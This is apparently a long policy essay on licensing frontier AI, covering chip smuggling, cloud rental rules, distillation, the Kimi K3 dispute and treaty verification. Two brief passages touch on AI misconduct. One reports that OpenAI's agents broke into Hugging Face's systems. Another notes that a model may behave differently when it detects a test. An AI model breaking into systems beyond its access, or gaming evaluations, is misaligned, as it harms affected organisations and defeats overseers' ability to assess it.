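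Token share is a poor measure of revenue share. In OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026), open-weight models rose from 31% of tokens in the first week of December 2025 to 78% in late November 2026, yet closed models accounted for nearly three-quarters of spending. The average token on a closed model therefore cost roughly ten times as much. *The AI ‘death zone’ is here* (Minevich, 2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic had about 12% of OpenRouter's tokens and half of the spending.

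Software agents account for much of the difference. They reread the same instructions and files many times, and the tokens count each time, although the supplier charges very little for them. Such rereading made up about 90% of the use of DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash in September and cost around 0.6 cents per million tokens, or about $6,000 per trillion.

Chinese developers don't necessarily receive the money customers pay to use their open-weight models, because several companies may compete to run the same model. An American cloud provider that downloads GLM-5.2 and sells access to it can keep the revenue. China gains influence when developers around the world build on its models, but an American export license would shift much less income to Chinese laboratories than the number of tokens their models process would suggest.

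## Enforcing a license across borders

In the compliance game, a firm obeys a license if the expected penalty for evading it, *pS*, exceeds the gain. Both the chance of detection, *p*, and the penalty, *S*, are lower when the firm is abroad. American inspectors can't enter a data center in Beijing, and an American court can't collect a fine from a company with no staff, property or customers in the United States. To bind a foreign developer, a government has to apply the license to something that the developer needs and the government can reach. The table lists the main candidates.

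| Point of control | Who controls it | What officials can observe | Sanction | Where leakage occurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | A few designers and manufacturers | Sales and customs records | Prosecution, no further chips | Resale after the first purchase |
| Data centers and cloud services | Their owners | Buildings, power use, customer records | Fines, no further chips | Rental from another country |
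| Model weights | The developer, until it publishes them | Publication, but seldom theft | Fines, prosecution | Copying |
| Online access | The developer and its resellers | Accounts, payments, patterns of use | Fines, closed accounts | Resold access, distillation |
| Staff | Employers and immigration officials | Employment and nationality | Prosecution, loss of a visa | Knowledge taken to a new job |
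| Sales at home | Domestic sellers and hosts | Public products and contracts | Exclusion from the market | Private downloads |

### Smuggled chips

The United States has the most leverage over chips, because nearly every developer of large models wants Nvidia's. Since October 2022, exporters have needed a license to send advanced chips to China. But the requirement gets harder to enforce each time a chip changes hands.

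Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved computing power equal to 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's AI computing power but 3% of the world's. This estimate combines two calculations. One starts from indictments and press investigations and adjusts for undetected cases, which gives 530,000. The other multiplies the number of dealers in China by their likely sales, which gives 700,000. The results are close, but the first calculation's adjustment is largely a guess, since Epoch AI assumes that between 10% and 80% of the smuggling has been detected.

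Two earlier estimates, from the think tank CNAS and the newsletter ChinaTalk, are similar but not independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method. Customs records are a better check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

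In the largest prosecution, the Justice Department accuses employees of the American server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips through a front company. The indictment explicitly states that servers worth $510 million reached China in April and May 2025. Investigators are also looking at Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors. Nvidia could find only about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to Megaspeed's former head. When Epoch AI published its estimate in April, courts had not ruled on most of the allegations it used.

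These cases can deter exporters and middlemen but barely affect the final buyers. Selling controlled chips is legal in China, and CNAS (2025) found 132 listings on three Chinese online marketplaces. *S* is therefore close to zero for a Chinese laboratory, and better detection changes its behavior only if it cuts off the supply.

The US government also uses less power than it has. A January 2026 rule allows chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200 to be sold to China case by case, and IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that it could permit sales of up to a million. An H200 does arithmetic as fast as an H100, so that many legal sales would exceed Epoch AI's central estimate for all smuggling through 2025. In June an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and over 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, which names foreign organizations that nobody may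 supply with American technology without a license. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. Trump has suggested that Commerce Secretary Lutnick may have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed for a similar reason.

### Rented computing

A developer can train on rented chips without importing them. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 were available to rent. That is roughly 14 times Epoch AI's central estimate for smuggling, though Chinese customers rented only some of the available chips. Until late 2026, American rules generally allowed these rentals unless the customer was under sanctions or the use was prohibited.

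A Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 narrowed this gap. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that anyone supplying advanced chips, anywhere in the world, now needs a license if they know the chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. A data center that was already serving such customers has 90 days to get a license or "face future export restrictions". That threat should push a cloud company that wants Nvidia's next chip to get a license, but an owner satisfied with its current chips can ignore it.

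The rule defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works on. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the limit is about 760 H100s. At 40% of their rated speed, they would take over seven months to do the 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations that Epoch AI estimates went into Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026. That is too slow for a frontier developer that releases a major model every six months, and splitting the chips among linked data centers would not avoid the limit, because the rule counts those centers as one. But the same chips could train Evo 2, one of the largest biological models, in about 12 weeks, so the rule has almost no effect on developers of biological models.

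The rule also changes competition among cloud companies. Suppliers now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the rule treats as likely routes for diversion. But sales to qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if the supplier reports them, so an American cloud company can stock a data center in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian one can. The exemption is defensible on security grounds because American courts can punish the American company.

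Officials can only enforce such a rule if they know who is renting. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the government needs a "Know Your Customer" scheme, similar to banks' identity checks, even to enforce its existing policies. The November rule moves toward this by requiring overseas data centers that serve Chinese customers to identify their end users.

### Weights, answers and people

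A license on closed weights controls them only while they stay secret, because nobody can recall published copies. At half a byte per parameter, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters takes up 1.4 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. The November rule also abolished the export category that the AI Diffusion Rule had created for the weights of advanced closed models. An official who wanted to control a particular model's weights would probably have to send its developer a letter, as Lutnick did with Anthropic.

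A foreign rival can distill a model that is offered online, training its own model on the answers, even if the weights never cross a border. Online access still seems easier to control in one respect, since the developer can see every account and close it. Developers can look for suspicious patterns of use, but a customer collecting training data may look much like one running a busy product. Selling only to a few hundred vetted organizations makes distillation much harder than selling to the public, but it also brings in less revenue. A license that required such vetting to slow foreign competitors would therefore reduce developers' sales at home.

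Controls on staff have worked where companies relied on Americans. In October 2022 the Commerce Department required American citizens and residents to get a license before supporting advanced chipmaking in China, and equipment makers quickly withdrew American employees from Chinese factories. But a Chinese AI laboratory can usually find staff of other nationalities, and researchers who move abroad keep their knowledge of how to train models.

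Falling training costs weaken all of these controls because developers need less from anyone else. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, took 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train, and gives it a score of 150 on its capability index. Kimi K2.5, released five months later, scored 148 with about an eleventh of the computation. The computation estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, and distillation may explain part of the saving. Still, at $2 an hour for an H100 running at 40% of its rated speed, the final training run for Kimi K2.5 would cost about $8 million, which many companies that have never built a model could afford.

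### Moonshot's Kimi K3

These weaknesses appeared together when Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026. *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk* (Yu, 2026) reports that the model approached the performance of leading American systems despite the company's comparatively limited computing resources.

Within days Michael Kratsios, the White House's science director, accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and using GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models" (Stan 2026, *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3*). The United States bars sales of these chips to Chinese firms. Kratsios also accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable on a large scale and hiding what it was doing. He distinguished covert theft from ordinary distillation, which he called fair. The government opened an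 investigation (Li 2026, *Kimi K3 under fire, Part 1*).

Moonshot has not disclosed which chips it used for training and did not respond to requests for comment. If it bought GB300 servers, the violation would be fairly clear, because American policy is to presumptively deny licenses to companies headquartered in China, even those operating elsewhere. It is less clear whether renting the servers in Thailand would be a violation. Morrison Foerster calls the November rule's assertions about the legal status of earlier arrangements of this kind contestable.

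The dates limit how much of K3 can have come from Fable. Anthropic sold Fable to the public for four days in June and again from the start of July, so Moonshot had at most about three weeks of public access before it announced K3. That could be enough to improve a nearly finished model, but most of the training must have happened earlier. Kratsios also referred to American models in general, and Moonshot could have distilled older ones for much longer.

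People who disagreed with the White House mostly disputed what to do about K3. Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia, argued for embracing Chinese AI instead of banning it, though his company had a financial interest in selling chips. Chinese officials and state media described the accusations as part of an effort to contain China's open-weight models, according to *Kimi K3 under fire, part 2* (Li, 2026). The commentary *Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for 'open' AI* (2026) said it was unclear whether the chip allegation was true but argued that, if it was, it showed how porous the controls already were.

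On July 27 Moonshot published the weights of K3, the largest open-weight model up to that time, which let developers everywhere, including in the United States, copy, modify and redistribute it. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) reports that Alibaba and a platform using Huawei's chips had already adapted their systems to run K3, so cutting off Nvidia's chips would not have stopped people from using it.

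If Congress had required a license for frontier models a year earlier, Moonshot could still have released K3 in China, where it built the model, without applying. American officials could have barred Moonshot from selling K3 in the United States, but the company was giving the weights away. They could have ordered American websites to delete the files, but foreign websites would have kept their copies. Tighter control of rented chips and of access to American models might have delayed K3, but both measures had to work before training finished. After that, only the Chinese government could have made Moonshot delay the release.

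### Proposals to restrict Chinese models

The US government can't stop Chinese developers from releasing models, so it has considered restricting those models in the United States. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* lists several options. In 2025 the administration considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. The Commerce Department weighed using the Entity List, and security agencies considered an official warning. By September 2026, Washington had "debated a ban and declined it", according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

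Each option would hurt different American firms. The hosting rule would push smaller hosts out of the business, because only a large cloud provider could accept open-ended liability for somebody else's model. A full ban or an official warning would help American developers but hurt startups that rely on cheap Chinese models. Doing nothing also has a drawback. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser, told Axios that leaving open models out of the August framework could give Chinese developers a "boost".

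The main practical objection to a ban is that banks and startups would obey it, while criminals would download the model anyway and attackers abroad would be unaffected. Defenders would also lose tools. For example, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, in its response when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July. A ban makes more sense against hidden flaws in a model's own behavior, because those flaws endanger the organizations that use the model, which are also the most likely to comply.

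A ban would also raise constitutional problems. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask in writing before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about encryption exports, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. Whether a model's weights count as speech is unsettled, because nobody can read them as a programmer reads code. Publishing research about a model, or modified code for running it, has a stronger claim to protection.

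The government's best precedent is *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), in which the Supreme Court upheld a law forcing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned. The Court relied on the risk that China would collect Americans' data, which is a weak argument for banning model weights that run on American computers. A president acting alone could also be blocked because Congress has excluded "informational materials" from the president's emergency economic powers. Federal judges relied partly on that exclusion in 2020 when they blocked Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. Barring federal agencies from using Chinese models would be legally much safer, since the government can choose its own software.

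### The case that enforcement works

Supporters of controls can point out that the supply of computing is concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including Chinese-made chips. Five American companies hold 71% of the world's total. Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and without foreign memory chips its share could fall to around 1% by 2028. The German Marshall Fund says that Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea control other essential parts of the supply chain, so Washington needs their help to keep this advantage.

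Large clusters are also hard to hide, because they need big buildings, cooling equipment and huge amounts of power. Working from outside, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the largest American one. This visibility limits how much training a country can do in secret, although knowing that a data center exists doesn't reveal what its owner is training.

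Large customers mostly obey the law as well. After the November rule, Asian data centers began sounding out American clients to replace Chinese demand, according to a headline in The Business Times, the Singapore newspaper that also published *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). They would have had no reason to do this if they expected to keep their Chinese customers.

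That report contains the best evidence that controls can slow a Chinese laboratory. Zhipu had planned to release its flagship model GLM-5.5 in November 2026 but missed the date, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation. The chip rule could delay the release into 2027. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. These accounts come from anonymous sources, and Zhipu did release a smaller model, GLM-5.4, that it says performs as well as much larger ones. But the accounts suggest that when governments and companies together control chips and access, they affect developers that a release license can't reach.

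This is a good reason to regulate the inputs to frontier training, but such regulation doesn't help with models that are already public or with biological models that need only a few hundred chips. The controls also give China more reason to develop its own chips, which would eventually remove the leverage they provide.

### How many months a license can buy

If foreign developers eventually match a licensed model and publish their own model's weights, the license controls the ability only until then. The lag of open-weight models behind closed ones roughly measures that period. Epoch AI put the average lag at four months for the first part of 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind on December 3.

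The lag is longer on some tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public ones and eight to ten months on private ones. The private results are probably closer to the truth, because developers can tune a model to a test they have seen. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that the best open model was six to seven months behind in October 2026 in hacking, the ability that the American review covers. SecureBio estimated a lag of about four months in biology. Specialized biological tools often have no lag, because eight of the 13 that RAND considers most dangerous were already open source.

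The value of the delay depends on how long it takes to build a defense. Suppose defenders need *d* months, and an equally capable open model appears *L* months after the closed one. If a license keeps the closed model away from attackers while defenders start work, the public is exposed for *d* − *L* months instead of *d*, or not at all if *L* is larger. With a lag of six months, a defense that takes three months is ready in time, but one that takes two years leaves the public exposed for 18 months. If defenders start only when the open model appears, the public is exposed for the full *d* months, starting *L* months later.

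Six months' warning can help protect software that updates itself. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at a cost of about $1,000 per release. With six months' warning, a browser maker can use a closed model to find flaws and can shorten the time between writing a fix and delivering it. A hospital with equipment that is hard to update needs much longer.

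A short delay usually helps less in biology because most defenses take longer to prepare. Suppliers might update their DNA-screening software within four months, but the first COVID-19 vaccines took about 11 months from the publication of the virus's genome to authorization, and building factories or stockpiles takes years. A delay of a few months would still matter if it removed even a small risk of an epidemic during that time. Suppose free access to a dangerous ability causes an expected $1 billion of harm a month until a defense is ready. Delaying access by four months would then be worth up to $4 billion, far more than the license costs in the earlier examples.

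Checks on cloud providers and restricted chips can control access to a model's capabilities for only a limited time. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year. Users can then get that performance without a cloud provider or a restricted chip.

The license can also change the lag. Foreign laboratories can't distill an American model while it is held back, which may slow them. But if they progress just as fast without it, a 30-day review uses up about a third of a 93-day lead, leaving the American developer only two months to sell its model before customers can download an equally good one.

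## Agreements among governments on licensing

Licensing would gain more time if several governments required it together, but each government benefits from the others' strict rules and bears the burden of its own.

### Why governments undercut each other

Suppose two countries each choose between a strict license and a lax one. A strict license costs the country that adopts it $10 billion a year in compliance and delay. It also makes a catastrophe less likely, and because epidemics cross borders, the lower risk is worth $20 billion a year to each country, whichever one adopts the license. If only one country is strict, $20 billion a year of business moves to the other. The table shows each country's gain, in billions of dollars a year, compared with both being lax.

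| | The other country is strict | The other country is lax |
|---|---|---|
| It is strict | 30 | −10 |
| It is lax | 40 | 0 |

Each of two countries does better with lax licensing whatever the other does, so both are lax, although each would gain $30 billion if both were strict. Firms face the same dilemma, but no authority can fine a government as reliably as a regulator can fine a firm.

Let *c* be the cost to a country of a strict license, *m* the business it loses by being strict alone, and *h* the value to each country of one strict license. Acting alone pays only if *h* > *c* + *m*. If *N* countries act together, each gains *Nh* − *c*, so an agreement pays if *h* > *c*/*N*. With ten countries, *c* = $10 billion and *m* = $20 billion, an agreement is worthwhile once *h* exceeds $1 billion, but no country will act alone until *h* exceeds $30 billion.

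A worse catastrophe can change the outcome. If *h* is $40 billion, each country gains by being strict whatever the other does. But some of the danger may move abroad along with the business. If half the danger moves, a lone strict license is worth only $20 billion to each country, and the country that adopts it again loses $10 billion on balance. Each country then wants to be strict only if the other is. If the other is strict, a country gains $70 billion by being strict too and $40 billion by being lax, so it should adopt the license if it sees more than a 25% chance that the other will. The countries' problem is then a lack of trust, which is easier to solve than a conflict of interest.

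A country with a large lead loses less business by being strict alone, because its customers can't find an equal product elsewhere. If being strict cost it only $5 billion of business in the original example, it would gain $5 billion a year even if the other country stayed lax. But a large lead makes it harder to agree on terms, because the leader will prefer a rule that preserves its lead by slowing everyone equally, while followers will prefer a fixed ceiling that lets them catch up.

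Agreements are also easier to keep if each side can see whether the other is complying. In the original example, a country that secretly breaks an agreement gains 40 a year instead of 30 until the other finds out, and nothing after that. If both expect the agreement to matter for four years, cheating gains more only if it stays hidden for more than three. If they expect the race to be over in a year, it only has to stay hidden for more than nine months, and a company can train a model in less time. Governments that expect powerful AI very soon therefore need much faster detection. Seeing a rival's compliance is different from seeing its progress, and in the models of competing laboratories, seeing a rival's progress can make a close race more dangerous.

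Stafford, Trager and Dafoe apply such reasoning to states in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022). According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), their model combines two older ones. It takes the security dilemma, in which states weigh power against the risk of catastrophe, from models of nuclear arms races, and it takes uncertainty and first-mover advantage from models of patent races. Two countries with equal nuclear arsenals can deter each other indefinitely, but a country that comes second in a patent race may get nothing, so the more a government thinks AI resembles a patent race, the less it will trust an agreement that leaves it slightly behind.

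### The argument over racing to deregulate

Many governments have concluded that they should regulate less. At a 2025 summit in Paris, US Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry". In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues that this reasoning fails even if national security is all that matters. Abiri says it assumes that a lead will last, that regulation slows innovation, and that being ahead makes a country safer.

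The evidence against a lasting lead in AI is strong. The performance gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from nine percent to two percent in 13 months, so a country that drops its safeguards to move faster gains a brief advantage but takes on a permanent risk. But because the race moves so fast, a country that slows down alone can lose its position within months.

Abiri is less convincing on innovation. He argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment, which may be true of large developers that currently have to guess what officials want. But regulation probably hurts small developers. The number of new apps fell by about half after Europe's privacy law, and many more firms began making medical devices after the FDA relaxed its rules.

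Abiri argues that deregulation first spreads tools for cyberattacks and misinformation, then the ability to make biological weapons, and eventually systems that nobody can control. A country's own models can cause all of these harms, so winning the AI race does not protect it from them.

The usual argument against restraint is that if a careful country holds back, a careless one will take the lead. Suppose a careful leader has a 1% chance of causing a disaster if it builds a powerful system first, and its rival has a 5% chance if the rival does. If the rival has a 20% chance of being first, the total risk is 1.8%. Precautions that halve the leader's own risk but raise the rival's chance of being first to 40% would increase the total to 2.3%.

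The reply depends on the rival being much more careless. If the rival's chance of causing a disaster were 2%, the same precautions would reduce the total risk from 1.2% to 1.1%. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's view that a technological lead is the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Moonshot's decision to remove hacking material from a model's training suggests that Chinese developers have some concern about the danger, though the company gave up little by doing so. In any case, the reply is an objection to acting alone, so it gives a careful country more reason to seek an agreement that also binds its rival.

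### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposes one way to make such an agreement attractive. An international organization would set minimum standards for overseeing AI, check whether each country's laws and regulators met them, and certify those countries that did. Each country would license its own companies. Members would refuse to import products from uncertified countries if AI had helped make them. They could also refuse to export chips and other inputs to those countries. Certification could require both restrictions, so that no member profited from trading with outsiders.

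If members of a licensing agreement bar imports from non-members, the pressure to join grows with membership. If a country earns $20 billion a year from exports that depend on AI, and a strict license costs it $10 billion, it gains by joining once members buy more than half of those exports. Until then, it does better by staying out, so a few large markets have to start the agreement.

Governments have used economic pressure before to get other countries to adopt common rules. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, publishes a "gray list" of countries with weak controls. Kida and Paetzold estimated in a 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper that listing reduces the capital flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of its GDP. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricted trade with countries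 that had not joined, and eventually every country joined.

The Montreal Protocol also shows where trade penalties become impractical. Customs officers can test whether a refrigerator contains a banned chemical, but they can't tell whether a manufacturer used one to clean a circuit board. In 1993 the parties decided that it was not feasible to ban products made with the chemicals but not containing them. Customs officers could almost never tell whether a product was made with AI. A car, for example, contains no trace of the model that helped to design it. Members would therefore probably have to limit the ban to AI services and a short list of other products.

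Small countries would find certification hard to refuse, but large ones might not. If the United States stayed out, Europe would have to ban American AI services that its own companies use every day. The Financial Action Task Force suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but did not blacklist the country in the following two years.

Under certification, any country with an adequate regulator could qualify and then build what it liked, so the present ranking of AI powers would not be locked in. Certification could still exclude countries that can't afford such a regulator. In a similar scheme for aviation, the FAA stops airlines from adding flights to the United States if their home regulator falls below international standards. Mexico's regulator was rated below those standards from May 2021 to September 2023, and during that time Mexican airlines could not add routes between the two countries,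 while their American competitors could.

### Recognizing each other's licenses

Under mutual recognition, a government accepts another's licenses as equal to its own. Aviation has worked this way since the Chicago Convention of 1944, which requires countries to accept each other's certificates for individual aircraft if the standards for issuing them meet an international minimum. The United States and Europe have a separate agreement to rely heavily on each other's checks of new aircraft designs.

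An agreement among governments would save an AI developer time more than money. Five licenses at $20 million each would cost $100 million, which a frontier company can afford. But five consecutive 30-day reviews would take 150 days, longer than the top closed models' 93-day lead over Moonshot's in early December.

Countries with similar regulators would join a licensing agreement first. They would stay for convenience, because a country that left would expose its exporters to repeated reviews. Firms from countries outside the agreement would face no penalty beyond having to apply separately in each market. The first members' regulators would gain some power, because countries that joined later would have to match standards already written.

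If governments recognize one another's licenses, developers may apply wherever approval is easiest. Shipowners have long registered vessels in countries such as Panama and Liberia, partly to avoid stricter rules at home. Governments responded by inspecting foreign ships in their own ports, which gives up some of the savings from recognition. AI regulators would need a similar right to retest models licensed abroad.

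Governments would also need to trust each other after a failure. After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, China grounded the model on March 11, 2019, two days before the FAA did. European officials then insisted on their own review and cleared the aircraft about two months after the FAA. Trust takes a long time to build even without a failure. The United States and the European Union agreed in 1998 to recognize each other's inspections of drug factories, but the FDA did not accept inspections by every EU member until 2019.

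Mutual recognition of AI licenses is even further away, because neither the United States nor the European Union issues them. They could start by accepting each other's tests. The American and British testing institutes jointly examined OpenAI's o1 before its full release in December 2024. Common testing methods would be useful whether or not licenses followed.

### Groups of suppliers

Countries that sell something every developer needs can agree to sell it only on shared conditions. The Nuclear Suppliers Group formed after India used a reactor and materials supplied for peaceful purposes to make the bomb it tested in 1974. Its 48 members publish common export guidelines, which are not legally binding. A member that refuses a sale tells the others, and they are supposed to consult it before making the same sale. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional weapons and dual-use technology,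 lets a member make a sale that another has refused.

An agreement on licensing AI would need only the few countries that make advanced chips, the machines that produce them, and the memory they use. Its main advantage is that a handful of governments can agree more easily than 190. Members could license exports to any country that agreed to license frontier AI training in return.

Each member would be tempted to sell while the others refused, and would worry about losing the market to foreign competitors. Delays in applying controls also weaken an agreement. The Netherlands and Japan agreed in early 2023 to restrict exports of chipmaking machines after the United States did, but the Dutch rules did not take effect until September. China's share of sales at the Dutch manufacturer ASML roughly doubled that year as Chinese buyers stocked up.

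Countries outside a supplier group would have reason to build their own chips. Bessent said in November that China, which could buy Nvidia's H200s under license, had ordered few because it was trying to develop its own chips. He thought Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind. If he is right about both, a supplier group would have influence now but lose it as Chinese chips improved.

This design is the most likely to preserve the lead of today's AI powers, because the countries that control the supply decide who else can develop frontier models. These countries also find it hard to apply the same rules to everyone. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its main condition, after the United States pressed for a nuclear trade deal. A powerful country that wanted to supply an ally's data centers could demand a similar exception.

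### A treaty with inspections

The strongest kind of agreement would limit training itself and provide for inspections. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a treaty requiring audits of developers whose training exceeds a set amount of computation. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause projects with unacceptable risks, which would amount to an international license. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that wants to stop the race to superintelligence, published a much stricter draft treaty in November 2025. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of every cluster larger than 16 H100 chips.

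The usual comparison is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. It limits nuclear-weapon status to countries that had exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967. The other parties promised not to acquire such weapons and to accept inspections. In return, they got a promise of access to peaceful nuclear technology and a vaguer promise that the five recognized powers would work toward disarmament. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built weapons. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

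An AI treaty could set the same rules for every country and still favor those already ahead. A cap of 10²⁴ operations is below the computation used to train Kimi K2.5, so nobody could legally train a replacement for today's best models by current methods, while the companies that own those models would keep them. Countries that are behind could demand access to the models, or to the computers that run them, as a condition of joining. Access to AI is more valuable than access to a research reactor, which makes this bargain more attractive than the similar bargain over nuclear technology, but the supplier could withdraw access suddenly, as customers learned in June 2026.

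For the United States and China, the main reason to stay in a licensing agreement would be fear that the other would resume the race. Smaller members might stay for access or to avoid sanctions. No treaty could force a country outside it to stop developing models if that country had its own chips.

### What inspectors could establish

The basic method for checking a training run is to repeat part of it. The developer records the training data and saves copies of the model's weights at intervals. An inspector picks a short stretch, reruns it and compares the result with the next saved copy. If they match, the records for that stretch are probably genuine. The check can take place in a sealed facility, so the inspector never takes the weights away.

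Inspectors can also sample chips. If the owner of a million registered chips uses 1% of them for a forbidden run, checking 300 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one used in the run. If the run needs only 700 chips, inspectors must check about 4,300 for the same chance. But sampling can't detect unregistered chips. After the Gulf War of 1991, nuclear inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a weapons program at undeclared sites while they were visiting its declared ones.

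*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification: security features inside chips, two kinds of monitoring device attached to them, and three methods that rely on people, including protection for whistleblowers. Anyone trying to cheat would have to defeat several layers at once. The paper concludes that governments could eventually verify compliance with rules on projects that use thousands of advanced chips, but that some of the devices do not yet exist and others need testing against determined attackers.

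Each government would also have to trust the devices. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspicions that its H20 chips contained a way for outsiders to track or disable them, which the company denied. A foreign intelligence agency could also use a feature that lets inspectors see what a chip is doing, so both sides would probably have to design and examine the monitoring equipment together.

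Even perfect records of computation would not show that a model was safe. Inspectors would still have to test its abilities, and a model may behave differently when it detects a test. Inspectors could also struggle to tell training from ordinary use, because reinforcement learning consists largely of generating answers, as serving customers does.

Larger projects are harder to hide. The table gives estimates of what a developer would need to finish different training runs in 90 days, assuming H100s running at 40% of their rated speed and using 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling.

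| Training run | Operations | Chips needed | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual American threshold | 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 45 megawatts |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 1,900 | 2.6 megawatts |
| Evo 2 | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 700 | 1 megawatt |
| Smallest ESM3 | 6 × 10²¹ | 2 | 3 kilowatts |

Verifying an agreement on frontier models gets harder as training becomes more efficient. A satellite can spot a new 45-megawatt data center, but it could not pick out the project that trained Kimi K2.5, which would need no more power than a large hospital. The smallest version of ESM3, a protein model, would escape verification altogether, because it could be trained in 11 days on sixteen H100s, which even the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement would leave unmonitored.

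Biological arms control already lacks a way to verify compliance. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspections, and the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret weapons program after signing it. Negotiators spent years on a verification plan, but the United States rejected it in 2001, partly because it doubted that inspectors could tell weapons work from legitimate research. An agreement on biological models would therefore work better if it covered DNA synthesis and dangerous data rather than model training. The Australia Group, through which governments informally coordinate export controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons, already lists certain DNA synthesizers and the software that runs them.

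### Diplomacy in late 2026

The broadest recent statement, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of November 9, 2026, does not create a license. Its text, published as Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), commits the signatories to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, to publishing the non-sensitive results in a standard format, and to sharing alerts about serious incidents. Developers promise a way to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. They support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".

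One clause of the Paris Call could eventually support mutual recognition. In it, signatories promise strict compliance with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", which would let a government adopt another's standard. But the Call sets no common limit on risk and no penalty for breaking a promise. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the Call lacks a means of enforcement.

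Published lists of the signatories differ. Stanciuc names France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. The Dutch government's list adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed, but Google and Meta did not. Bessent took part in the discussions, but neither the United States nor China signed. The Call therefore includes promises from some of the leading American developers, but it does not include the US government, which could enforce those promises.

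On November 23 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). A UN process would let countries that build no frontier models take part, unlike supplier groups and talks between great powers. But Guterres's term ends on December 31, so his successor would have to lead most of the process, and the UN can't impose a framework on the United States or China, which can both veto Security Council resolutions.

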